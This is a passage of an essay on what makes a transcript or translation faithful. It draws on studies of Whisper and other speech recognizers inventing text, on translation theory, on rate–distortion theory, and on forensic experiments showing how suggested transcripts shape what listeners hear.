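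Hearing words does draw on a listener's assumptions, but it doesn't follow that the words themselves depend on those assumptions. One of the men whose speech Harrington and colleagues analyzed mentioned Gurmukhi, the script in which Sikh scripture is written, and the recognizer wrote "good monkey". A listener who knows the term is more likely to hear it, so here background knowledge makes the transcript more accurate. Listeners can also mishear because they expect the wrong thing. If the sound is very poor, they may be relying almost entirely on expectation, and replaying the tape won't help much. Hammersley's comparison with the novelist is limited to talk that a listener can hear fairly easily, and his claim about one true version needs the same limit.

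A narrower claim still holds. Where speech is clear, the recording fixes a sequence of words, though not always how to spell them or whether to keep every "um". If one transcript has "I told him" and another has "I told them", at least one is wrong. Where speech is unclear, the speaker still said particular words, but the recording may rule out only some of the possibilities. How much of a typical recording counts as clear depends on how often trained listeners agree.

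### Sentences nobody spoke

Speech recognizers sometimes write sentences with no basis in the recording. People who disagree about how to handle fillers, dialect and layout can still agree that this *invented text* is wrong, because no transcription style allows it.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of the problem. It tested Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, on nearly 40 hours of interviews from a research archive. Some of the 437 participants had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The team cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, once in April 2023 and once in May. They then checked by hand the segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript.

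One participant had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper changed this slightly and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May, it instead added a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash. The team found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. They judged that 38% of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as made-up violence, names or illnesses. In one, a boy in a story may have been about to take an umbrella, but Whisper wrote that he "killed a number of people".

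The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were part of the cause, since the recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length, against 15% for the control group. This fits how such recognizers work, since they predict likely words from both the audio and the text they have already produced. When the audio contains little speech, they may continue with whatever text is common. The method probably missed some cases, because it could not detect an invented sentence that appeared identically in the transcripts from both months.

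By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Recognizers from five other companies produced nothing comparable on the same segments, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But this was a weak test of the competitors, because the team had picked those segments for Whisper's failures, and other recognizers might have failed on different ones.

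Later work shows that speech recognizers can invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognizers on recordings of company earnings calls. Paid annotators marked any text that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio. They found it in 21% to 44% of transcripts, depending on the recognizer. These rates are far above those in normal use, because the team chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. Much of the invented text was short, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". A low word error rate doesn't rule out invented text, which appeared in some transcripts with rates as low as 6%.

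Other researchers have used audio with no speech, for which a strict transcript would be empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) varied the type and length of the sounds, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that study's overall result. Two other 2026 papers tested the same version of Whisper, large-v3, which people still download about 4.6 million times a month: Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* and Aparin, Popov and colleagues' *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) covers recognizers from other developers, and Mansoor and colleagues tested several OpenAI services in October and November 2026.

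| Source of the result | Recognizer | Audio without speech | Clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* | Whisper large-v3 | Varied sounds | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of near-silence | 61.9% (words only) |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 600 clips of music | 97.0% (words only) |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Varied sounds | 86.9% |
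| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Funasr-ASR | Noise | 29.3% |
| Mansoor and colleagues | Whisper-1 | 10 clips of silence and noise | 10 of 10 |
| Mansoor and colleagues | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | The same 10 clips | 0 of 10 |

Results for large-v3 differ so much partly because researchers test it on different sounds and partly because they count different outputs as invented text. On Zolkepli's near-silent clips, the rate rises from 61.9% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* treats any text as invented, including markers for applause and spellings of animal noises. Hammersley would class some of these outputs as descriptions, and "[applause]" accurately describes a recording of applause.

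Differences in transcription style can also be mistaken for invented words when the audio does contain speech. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the extra words an ElevenLabs recognizer added were never said. That may be too harsh, because their reference transcripts leave out fillers such as "um", which this recognizer includes by default.

A recognizer can avoid inventing text by writing less, but then it may leave out real speech. Zolkepli measured both effects.

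| Version of Whisper | Near-silent clips that produced words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| A Malaysian version trained partly on noise | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best retrained version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malaysian version had learned to output no text, even when people were talking. Zolkepli trained Whisper on clips without speech and on clips where a voice really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model outperformed the original on both measures, but it still produced text for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices.

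Mansoor and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used a filter to remove silence from audio before Whisper transcribed it. The filter stopped the invented text on their ten clips, but it also removed quiet speech, and the word error rate on whispered English rose from 10% to 51%. Transcribing speech and writing nothing during silence are still compatible requirements, and the recording is the standard for both.

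Invented text is strong evidence against the idea that every transcript is just another telling, but weaker evidence for Hammersley's claim that only one version is true. An invented recipe is easy to reject, and rejecting it doesn't settle the harder cases. Ordinary misheard words are a better test of Hammersley's claim.

### Misheard words and differences of style

Harrington and colleagues studied such errors in a paper from November 2026. They used an existing collection of recordings in which young men from Bradford and Leicester talk in pairs in a quiet room, each with his own microphone. They took about five minutes of speech from each of thirteen men and transcribed it with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to keep fillers and invent less. They found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the text. Of these, 59% were substitutions, 37% were missing words and 4% were added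 words. They counted a misheard phrase as one error, so "some of us" for "summer's" counts once, whereas the usual word error rate would count it three times.

They then judged whether each substitution kept the speaker's meaning.

| Said | Written | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| gonna | going to | Style, meaning kept |
| they was | they were | Standardized grammar, meaning kept |
| Something along those lines | Something on those lines | Different word, meaning kept |
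| both of us | both of you | Different word, meaning changed |
| gum | gun | Different word, meaning changed |
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | Different word, meaning changed |

Roughly 700 substitutions, or 88.5%, changed the meaning. Differences of style can't explain a change like "did" to "didn't". The other 11.5% included both differences of style and harmless mistakes, like "on" for "along", so style explains at most about a ninth of the substitutions in this study.

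That seems to conflict with the finding by Wagner and colleagues that mismatched style can cause up to 60% of the reported word error rate. But the way the references were made explains much of the gap. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output, and both the reference and the output were meant to include fillers. Benchmarks often compare transcripts made in different styles, which adds many differences unrelated to mishearing. The judgments about meaning were also subjective, as Harrington and colleagues acknowledge, and a different panel might have reached different ones.

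Style plays a larger part in the missing words, about 30% of which came where a speaker hesitated, repeated something or broke off. A clean transcript would leave out much of that on purpose. But CrisperWhisper also skipped eleven seconds of one man's speech, around 50 words. The study found only one error that resembled invented text, a fifteen-word remark that the recognizer transcribed twice. So in good recording conditions, misrecognized words were a much bigger problem than invented ones.

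Transcription errors can also be hard to spot. More than a quarter of the substitutions made sense and sounded like what the man had said, but changed the meaning. All three authors were trained in phonetics and checked the transcripts in turn, yet they missed several errors in the early rounds. Ashmore and Reed described this effect, in which people who have read a transcript tend to hear it on the tape. The three authors did find the errors when they listened again, so what they heard did not depend completely on the transcript.

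In 69 places, however, they decided that they couldn't reliably tell what the speaker had said, even after repeated listening. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Some of the 57 guesses may be right, but nobody can check them against the recording, and a reader of the transcript can't tell them apart from the words the men spoke clearly.

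## The view that faithfulness depends on the purpose

A sociologist who wants to know what young men in Bradford talk about could probably accept CrisperWhisper's 57 guesses at unclear speech. A lawyer who wanted to quote one of those passages in court couldn't. On one view, "faithful" is incomplete until someone names a use, just as "big enough" is, so the two readers differ in more than how strict they are. Nobody can say whether a box is big enough without knowing what has to go in it, but once they know, the answer depends on the size of the box and not on anyone's opinion.

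The view has its fullest development in the study of translation, where keeping the same words isn't an option.

### Nida and the holy kiss

In *Principles of Correspondence*, the linguist and Bible translation specialist Eugene Nida (1964) argued that no two languages match in what their words mean or how they arrange them, so "there can be no fully exact translations". He attributed differences between translations to the kind of message, the translator's purpose and the audience. For example, a San Blas storyteller wants only to amuse people. An ethnographer who translates the same story may want to show readers something about the personality of the San Blas people, and will keep details that a translator who wanted to amuse readers would cut.

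Nida distinguished two aims. A translator who wants *formal equivalence* matches the form and content of the original as closely as possible, and uses footnotes to explain what readers may find strange. One who wants *dynamic equivalence* tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a note that this was a customary greeting in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips, whose version Nida cites as a leading example of the dynamic approach, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

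Each version can mislead some readers. Without the footnote, a modern reader may imagine something more intimate than a greeting. The handshake conveys that Paul is asking for a warm greeting but gives a false idea of what early Christians did. Phillips's version might serve well in a sermon, but it would not help a historian of manners.

Dynamic equivalence is hard to check, since nobody can find out how first-century Romans responded to the kiss. It also assumes that the translation should serve the same purpose as the original, which isn't always what people need. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, gives two counterexamples from the German theorist Katharina Reiß. Jonathan Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels* to attack the British government of the day, but translators now usually treat it as entertaining fiction. And analysts abroad may want a translation of an election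 speech to find out what policies the candidate presented and how, so a translation that reproduced the original's effect by mainly making them want to vote for the candidate would be little use to them.

### Purpose as the highest rule

In the late 1970s, Hans Vermeer, who worked with Reiß, made purpose the basis of a theory of translation. He called it *skopos theory*, after a Greek word for aim. Reiß and Vermeer (2014) state the theory's main rule as a formula in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, first published in German in 1984. The formula, Trl = f(Sk), means that a translation is a function of its purpose. They accept the slogan that "the end justifies the means", but add that the purposes themselves must be reasonable.

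Reiß and Vermeer use the first chapter of Genesis as an example. A translator who wants it to work as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words, even if some of the meaning is lost. If the aim is a beautiful text, the standards of beauty in the new language matter more than the original wording. If the aim is to inform, the meaning comes first. They conclude that no translation is "the" translation of a text.

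They also require a translation to make sense to its readers and to be coherent with its source. They call coherence with the source *fidelity* and rank it last of their five rules. Purpose ranks first, and making sense to readers ranks above fidelity.

A translator guided by purpose could even change the events a text reports. In one medieval chronicle, people see a comet, take it as a sign of war and rush to secure their belongings. Comets don't terrify modern readers, so a close translation turns an alarming report into a curiosity about old superstitions. Reiß and Vermeer observe that a translator could restore the terror by replacing the comet with a foreign power's declaration of war. They say that we don't translate this way, but that we could.

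The translator who did so might produce an effective text, but most people would hesitate to call it faithful to the chronicle. Skopos theory tends to combine two claims that should be separated here. The first is that the purpose decides how much faithfulness matters compared with other virtues, such as being frightening or easy to read. That may well be true, but it doesn't change what "faithful" means. The second is that the purpose decides which features of the source a faithful output has to keep. Only the second claim makes faithfulness itself depend on the purpose. Genesis illustrates it better than the comet does, because the Hebrew has both sounds and meanings, and a translator can be faithful to one by sacrificing the other.

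The linguist Werner Koller objected that translation proper must be judged against the source, whatever the translation is for. According to Schäffner's *Skopos theory*, defenders of the theory reply that they are using a wider definition of translation, which includes paraphrase and some kinds of adaptation. Schäffner also points out that fidelity to the source is itself one possible purpose, so the theory doesn't favor free translation in general. The reply about definitions doesn't answer Koller's point as it applies to faithfulness, which surely has to be judged against the source. But that judgment still requires deciding which features of the source to compare, since a text such as Genesis has both sounds and meanings.

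### Pictures, maps and transcripts

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument about pictures in *Languages of Art* (1968), against the advice that a painter who wants a faithful picture should copy the object "just as it is". According to the lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, he answered that an object is many ways at once, and none of these is *the* way it is. In the version of his example in Kortbein's course notes, *Nelson Goodman, "Reality Remade"*, the sitter is a man, a bunch of atoms, a fiddler and a friend. The tenant's "I ain't never signed nothing" is likewise a denial, a piece of dialect and a stretch of sound. A transcriber told to copy it just as it is still has to choose which of these to copy.

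Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, ties representation to use even more closely. He writes, in a book on scientific representation quoted in Times Higher Education's *Book of the week*, that things represent only in the sense that people have "used, made, or taken" them to do so. The reviewer applies this to Francis Bacon's painting of Pope Innocent X, which Bacon based on a portrait by Velázquez. An art critic may take it as a picture of Velázquez's canvas, while an ordinary gallery visitor takes it as a picture of the pope.

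How the painting is used can determine what it is a picture of, but not whether the picture is accurate. If the critic compares the chair in Bacon's painting with the one in the Velázquez, the result doesn't depend on what the critic hoped to find. Similarly, a housing officer can decide to treat a transcript as a record of the tenant's claims and ignore the dialect, but that decision doesn't affect whether the tenant claimed to have signed.

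Helen Fraser, who studies recorded evidence at the University of Melbourne, reaches a similar position from practical cases. *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts* (Fraser, 2022) compares a transcript to a map, which can't show everything about a territory and is valuable only if it helps the people who use it. Fraser criticizes the "transduction misconception", her term for the belief that transcribing just means copying words mechanically from sound to paper.

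Fraser divides the process into three stages: recording speech, transcribing it, and interpreting and using the transcript. She asks what could affect the result at each stage. For the recording, this includes the equipment and how formally people were speaking. For the transcript, it includes the transcriber's training, what they expect to hear and who checks their work. For its use, it includes whether readers understand the transcript's conventions and whether their purpose matches the one the transcriber had in mind. A good transcript can therefore fail at the last stage if someone uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

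Fraser compares court transcripts with those linguists make for research. Court transcribers remove hesitations and false starts, which makes the record easier to read and gives a respectful impression of the proceedings. The lawyers and judges who were in the room then check it. This process mostly works well, although Fraser notes serious problems with witnesses who speak nonstandard dialects. But a linguist studying how barristers put pressure on witnesses may need the hesitations that the court removed, and usually has to make a new transcript from the audio. A court couldn't use the linguist's version either, because few lawyers can read the notation. Even linguists can rarely reuse each other's transcripts for a different project.

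Fraser treats a great deal as relative to purpose, but she expects the words to be right in both kinds of transcript. She insists that the linguist's special symbols add to a reliable record of the words and can't replace one. Symbols can even hide mistakes, since they impress outsiders and make a wrong word harder to notice.

### Counting what is lost

Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, has an exact version of this view. Its founder, Claude Shannon, developed *rate–distortion theory* to work out how far a message can be compressed if the receiver will accept some loss. The user first chooses a measure d(source, output), which gives each possible output a number for how much it loses. The number is zero if nothing that matters to the user has gone missing or changed. A system is faithful within a tolerance D if its average loss over the sources it will meet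 is no more than D:

E[d(source, output)] ≤ D

E stands for the expected, or average, value. Shannon called a requirement of this kind a "fidelity criterion". Loss is defined only relative to some d, which the user of the theory chooses.

The tenant's remark shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose one measure counts changed facts, and another counts how many of four features of the tenant's speech are missing: the cut-off "I-", the "um", the "ain't" and the second negative, "nothing".

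| Transcript | Changed facts | Lost features of speech |
|---|---|---|
| I told him I never signed anything. | 0 | 4 |
| I- I told them, um, I ain't never signed nothing. | 1 | 0 |
| I- I told him, um, I have signed something. | 1 | 2 |
| I- I told him, um, I ain't never signed nothing. | 0 | 0 |

The standardized transcript in the top row keeps every fact but loses all four features. The one below it keeps all the features but has "them" where the speaker said "him". A housing officer should prefer the standardized transcript, while a dialect researcher should prefer the other.

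Someone who cares about both could add the two scores, counting each changed fact as w lost features. The standardized transcript then scores 4 and the misheard one scores w. Lower is better, so the standardized one is better if w is greater than 4. The value of w has to be chosen based on what the transcript is for.

The same reversal can happen with whole systems. Imagine a recognizer that never changes a fact but loses four features in every remark, and another that keeps every feature but changes a fact in one remark out of ten. Their average losses are 0 facts and 4 features for one, and 0.1 facts and 0 features for the other. If the housing officer will tolerate 0.05 changed facts per remark, only the standardizing recognizer is good enough. If the researcher will tolerate one lost feature per remark, only the other one is. (Real recognizers also change places in the rankings when scorers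 switch to a different reference.)

Counting changed facts has the same weakness as word error rate, since it gives a misheard "him" the same weight as a reversed denial. A better measure would weight the reversed denial much more heavily. Averages can also hide rare, severe errors. A recognizer that reverses one denial in a thousand has a tiny average loss, but that one error could seriously harm the tenant who made the denial. For a legal record, it would make sense to limit the chance of a severe error as well as the average loss.

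Despite the reversal, the housing officer's and the researcher's requirements are compatible, because a correct verbatim transcript (the bottom row of the table) scores zero on both measures. But if a third reader counts every "um" and cut-off word left on the page as a loss, no transcript can score zero with both that reader and the dialect researcher. If the researcher will accept two lost features, "I told him I ain't never signed nothing" satisfies all three readers. Whether a set of requirements is a coherent target can therefore depend on how much loss each reader tolerates, as well as on what each reader counts as a loss. A theorem about translation systems establishes a comparable conflict between accuracy and naturalness.

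Length adds another constraint. The "rate" in rate–distortion theory is the amount of information about the source that an output carries, and the theory gives the lowest rate at which a system can stay within a tolerance D:

R(D) = the smallest I(source; output) for which E[d(source, output)] ≤ D

I(source; output) is the *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much a reader can learn about the source from the output. Lowering the tolerance never reduces the information required and usually increases it. A strict word limit may therefore prevent even the best summarizer from keeping the loss below some level. If the summarizer has room for only one yes-or-no fact, it can report either that the tenant denied signing or that the tenant had spoken to a man, and d determines which omission is worse.

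### A medical note with three readers

Doctors increasingly use AI to write up consultations from recordings. A single note often has to serve several readers. The next clinician reads it to decide on treatment, the patient may read it online, and the insurer may use it to check a bill.

In a made-up example, a woman with high blood pressure tells her doctor that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. She is frightened because her father had the same feeling before a heart attack. She hasn't fainted, and she takes her tablets "most days". The doctor orders a heart tracing and a blood test. An AI-written note might differ from the conversation in several ways, which would plausibly affect the three readers as follows.

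| Change in the note | Next clinician | Patient | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out her fear | Minor loss, unless it affects her care | Her main reason for coming is missing | No loss |
| Leaves out the blood test | May order it again or fail to look for the result | May not know to expect a result | Can't match the bill to the visit |
| Says she takes her tablets every day | May wrongly raise the dose | Her own account is wrong | Little effect on this bill |
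| Adds a normal heart examination that nobody carried out | May rule out a problem nobody checked for | Knows it didn't happen | May pay for work nobody did |

The view that faithfulness depends on purpose explains the omissions well. A usable note can't include the whole conversation, and no choice of what to drop suits all three readers equally. How the wording is understood also depends on the reader. Doctors conventionally write "denies fainting" when a patient says she hasn't fainted. A colleague reads this as a plain report, but the patient may think the doctor suspects her of lying.

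The view explains additions less well. The invented examination is a fault for every reader in the table, as a false report of suicidal ideation would be in a social worker's file. A reader's purpose affects how much harm the error does, but we can tell it's an error without knowing that purpose. Similarly, the change from "most days" to "every day" may not matter to an insurer, but the note still misreports what she said.

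The doctor may also have listened to the woman's heart without saying anything, in which case the recording contains no findings from that examination. A note that included them would be true of the visit, but the AI would have had no basis for them in the recording. The doctor has to add them, and it would help later readers to know that the doctor did.

### Can a purpose excuse any distortion?

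The landlord in the lease dispute also has a purpose, and a transcript in which the tenant admits signing would serve it very well. If the user may choose any measure, the landlord can choose one that gives this transcript a loss of zero. Mathematically, the user could even choose a measure that gives every output a loss of zero, which would make every system perfectly faithful.

Translators saw this problem early. Anthony Pym complained that functional theories produce "mercenary experts" who will serve any purpose they are paid to serve. Christiane Nord, who trained under Reiß and Vermeer, concedes in *Function plus Loyalty* (2007) that people could easily read the skopos rule as permission to manipulate the source however the client likes. She therefore adds a principle of *loyalty*. Translators have a responsibility to the author, the client and the readers, and this limits the purposes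 they may accept. In particular, they mustn't turn the author's intentions into their opposite.

Nord distinguishes loyalty to the author and reader from closeness to the words. The Greek word *porneia* means prostitution, adultery, incest or other things in different parts of the New Testament. Many translators use one word for it throughout, such as "fornication" in English or *Unzucht* in German. Nord says that English readers take Paul to be condemning sex outside marriage and find him old-fashioned. German readers associate *Unzucht* with sexual practices that the law used to punish, so they agree with Paul and assume that he means other people. Paul wanted his readers to change how they lived, so on Nord's account the consistent translation is faithful to the surface of the text but disloyal to both Paul and the reader.

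In their German New Testament of 1999, Nord and the theologian Klaus Berger instead used phrases built on the colloquial German word *Sex*, including one that Nord renders in English as "sex scandal". One reviewer called this modernization "completely idiotic". Nord answers that they had explained their method in the preface, and that once translators have declared a purpose, critics can judge only whether the translation achieves it. That seems too generous to translators, because critics can still ask whether Paul meant anything like these phrases, even if readers were warned about them.

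Loyalty rules out the landlord's transcript, which reverses the tenant's message. It is a less certain guide when speakers don't want an accurate record. A suspect who lets something slip in a police interview would probably want it left out of the transcript, but a court needs it. Nord says that respecting people's intentions doesn't mean doing what they want, but this leaves a lot to the translator's judgment.

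For recordings, a simpler limit is mostly enough. A purpose can determine which features of the source count and how much each one matters, but it can't make an output accurate if the output misreports one of those features. The landlord cares whether the tenant admitted signing, because a transcript without that admission would be worthless to him. A measure that ignores that the transcript changed the tenant's denial into an admission tracks how useful the transcript is to the landlord, not how well it represents the tenant.

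### When speaker and reader want different things

An honest user can still want something the speaker doesn't. The tenant may prefer the standardized version out of worry that a tribunal will think less of someone who says "ain't never signed nothing". Another tenant might find the same correction insulting. The dialect researcher wants the original grammar in either case.

Nord accepts that the author, the client and the readers may have expectations that no single translation could meet. She asks translators to foresee such conflicts and explain what they have done. In the abstract of *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, she describes this as a duty not to deceive users by breaking the conventions they rely on without telling them. This rule is reasonable and keeps readers informed, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should come first. In practice the client pays and often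 decides. Fraser remarks that court transcripts developed over centuries to meet the needs of society, "or at least of its dominant sectors".

Readers may also want a clearer text than the author wrote. A line in the opening of John's Gospel can mean either that the darkness didn't understand the light or that it couldn't overcome it. Berger and Nord chose the second reading, translating it as darkness "did not swallow the light". They argued that biblical authors tend to speak concretely, and that nobody attracts followers by telling them the cause is hopeless. Nord thinks loyalty to readers without theological training requires a clear choice like this, as long as the translators disclose and justify it, for example in a footnote. But if John meant both, the clear version loses one of his meanings.

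Sometimes one output can satisfy everyone, as the correct verbatim transcript did for the housing officer and the researcher. Otherwise it may be better to make two. A clinic could keep "denies fainting" in the doctor's note and tell the patient "You said you haven't fainted." The versions can differ in wording and detail, but someone has to make sure they agree on the facts.

### Uses nobody planned for

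Naming a purpose doesn't help if people later use the record for something else. This is well documented for police interviews in Australia and the UK. Fraser describes how the police may use the transcript to refresh their memories, and solicitors on both sides then prepare their arguments from it. If the case reaches trial, barristers may read parts aloud with their own intonation and pauses. The jury may never hear the suspect's voice, because playing the recording isn't required. A pause or hesitant tone could matter a lot to the jury even if it didn't matter to the typist.

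Translation theory only partly addresses the problem of unforeseen uses. Schäffner reports that skopos theorists accept that people may use a text in unforeseen ways, and that they treat the translation as a text in its own right with its own possible uses. This position suits a novel better than a police interview, where the jury needs the transcript only to learn what the suspect said. Reiß and Vermeer also describe translation as irreversible, which is true of transcription too.

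One precaution is to keep more detail than the first reader needs, because a verbatim transcript can be cleaned up later, while restoring detail to a clean one requires the audio. But Fraser doubts that interview transcribers should add elaborate notation for pauses and tone. She argues that it takes long training and brings in the transcriber's own interpretation, which lawyers on opposing sides should be free to reject. She would rather have transcribers get the words right and lawyers listen to the recording. Since lawyers are short of time, she suggests testing a system in which transcribers add a margin note wherever the talk goes beyond a simple exchange of information.

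This depends on somebody keeping the recording. A clinic that deletes its audio once the doctor has signed the note protects patients' privacy somewhat. But suppose the woman with chest pain later complains that nobody took her fear seriously. If the note left out her fear because the next clinician and the insurer didn't need it, the clinic can't check whether she mentioned it.

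## Do listeners and speech recognizers agree on one transcript?

Keeping a recording only helps if listeners can work out what it contains. If careful listeners usually agree on the words, those words are a standard for any transcript, as Hammersley thinks. If they don't, Bucholtz's doubts about a "correct" version look much stronger.

Only disagreements about which words were heard are evidence on this point. Transcribers who differ in style may have heard the same words, and they can resolve the difference by agreeing on instructions, without replaying the recording. Word error rate counts both kinds of disagreement, so a high rate between two transcripts doesn't show that anyone misheard.

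### Hearing what a transcript suggests

Listeners disagree most about poor recordings. Police who hide a microphone can't control the background noise or where people stand, so secret recordings are often very hard to follow. Australian courts let detectives supply transcripts to help the jury. Fraser's *Forensic Transcription* describes a murder trial in which the verdict depended on when the defendant and the killer had made a pact. The defendant was guilty of murder if they made it before the killing, but of a much less serious crime if they made it afterwards to conceal the killing. The detective transcribed one whispered remark as "at the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and the court sentenced him to thirty years. Fraser examined the recording after the trial and concluded that the sounds don't support those words at all.

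Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, played one minute of this recording to 76 native English speakers, who could replay it as often as they liked. They knew only that it might be related to forensics. Almost all (93%) wrote "money" in the third quarter of the minute, but they agreed on little else. Around that word, people heard mentions of a garden shed, mortgages, a "doctor croissant" and the Amish.

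Fraser then asked about half the listeners to find the detective's phrase in the recording, and the others to find "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser had made up because some of the whispered syllables vaguely resemble it.

| Phrase | Wrote it before the suggestion | Said they heard it in the expected place | Wrote it there after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" (made up) | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 | 24 of 30 |
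| "At the start we made a pact" (the detective's) | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 | 7 of 31 |

The last column covers only the people who chose to transcribe the clip a second time. All 37 listeners who listened for the made-up phrase said they heard it, and 25 of them were sure. The suggestion also changed what they heard elsewhere in the clip. In the first quarter of the minute, which doesn't contain the syllables that inspired the phrase, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" before the suggestion and 37% afterwards.

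Far fewer listeners accepted the detective's phrase than the made-up one, which fits the sound better. But a story can make up for a poor fit. In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) played the same remark as part of a story like the one told at the trial, and most participants then accepted the detective's phrase. Many of them relied on it when they judged whether the speaker was guilty, so words they believed because of the story then seemed to confirm it.

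Correcting the transcript afterwards doesn't always change what listeners hear. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011) tested 190 participants on a disputed remark from a phone call in another case. None of them heard "I shot the prick" until the researchers suggested it, and then about a third did. About half of those still heard it after learning that experts on both sides had rejected it.

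So when listeners have all read the same transcript, their agreement is weak evidence that the words are on the tape. Unprompted agreement is better evidence, but not conclusive. In the 2018 experiment, 20 of the 76 listeners wrote "bank account" before anyone suggested it, and Fraser thinks people would have accepted "barbecue" in the same place about as readily. She argues against "Adelaide bank account" based on the sound. Of the 24 people who wrote the phrase after the suggestion, 23 wrote nothing for the syllables on either side. She concludes that nobody knows what the man said at that point.

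Like Hammersley, Fraser assumes that the man said something in particular. But the experiments show that this assumption is little help to a court when the sound is this bad. We can't infer from them how much agreement to expect on a clear recording, because Fraser chose this one for being unclear.

### Court reporters and a known script

Researchers can measure mishearing directly if they know the words in advance. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool, on everyday sentences in African American English. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's blog post of the same title, nine native speakers of the dialect read out sentences that the team had collected from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds of silence to write it down. They said the sound was better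 than they were used to in court.

Court reporters in Philadelphia must be certified at 95% accuracy, but none of the 27 tested reached that level. On average, they transcribed 82.9% of words and 59.5% of sentences correctly. In 31% of their transcriptions, they changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened.

| The speaker read | A reporter wrote |
|---|---|
| he don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood |
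| He a delivery man | he's Larry, man |
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me |
| Mark sister friend been got married | Wallets is the friend big |

No transcription style turns a delivery man into Larry, so these are errors of hearing.

The researchers also asked the reporters to put each sentence into "classroom English", which isn't part of their job. On average, they got a third of them right. Some reporters wrote every word correctly and still got the meaning wrong. In African American English, a stressed "been" places an event in the distant past, so "I been did my homework" means the speaker finished it long ago. A reporter who didn't know this could transcribe the sentence perfectly without understanding it, or could fail to recognize "been" because it seemed to make no sense there. Hammersley's account predicts the second kind of mistake, since he accepts that people recognize words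 partly by grasping what the speaker could mean.

The reporters' background seems to have affected their accuracy, which supports Bucholtz's account of why transcripts go wrong. Their certification is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, and many of them assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals. Black reporters didn't do significantly better than white ones, although there was weak evidence that they followed the accents better. However, Jones and colleagues can say that the reporters were wrong, and not merely different, because a script exists, which supports Hammersley's account of what makes a transcript wrong.

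Accuracy in a real trial may be higher or lower. The team picked its sentences for their dialect features, so the sentences probably contain more of these features than most testimony does. A reporter in court also knows what the case is about, which should help with sentences that are puzzling in isolation, though Fraser's results suggest that this knowledge could also mislead the reporter.

Some disputes are hard to classify as matters of either hearing or style. Jones and Kalbfeld mention a defendant who said "I want a lawyer, dawg" and didn't get one, on the ground that dogs can't be lawyers. A typist who catches every sound still has to choose between "lawyer, dawg" and "lawyer dog". The two differ in spelling and punctuation, but only the first contains a request for a lawyer.

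### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Ordinary speech doesn't come with a script, so developers rely on professional transcripts as references. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, the study that defined transcription style, Annika Heuser and colleagues compared six transcripts of about ten hours of interviews in African American English. Linguists who knew the dialect made one. The researchers ordered three verbatim transcripts from commercial transcribers, two from Rev and one from Amberscript. One of the Rev orders included a note that the speakers were African American. Rev's speech recognizer and OpenAI's Whisper produced the remaining two transcripts.

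Heuser and colleagues scored the human transcripts against each other, treating one of each pair as a machine's output, and found word error rates of about 10% to 20%. Developers often report lower rates for recognizers, so a machine can match its reference transcript more closely than a second professional would. A recognizer's error rate could also change by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript it was scored against.

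To find out how much of this was style, the researchers wrote automatic tests for three kinds of difference. Fillers, restarts and repetitions accounted for the largest share, the dialect's grammar for the next largest, and short forms such as "gonna" for very little. The differences in grammar may come partly from the instruction in Rev's style guide to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who was taught that the dialect is bad grammar can't follow both parts of that instruction for a sentence like "He a delivery man".

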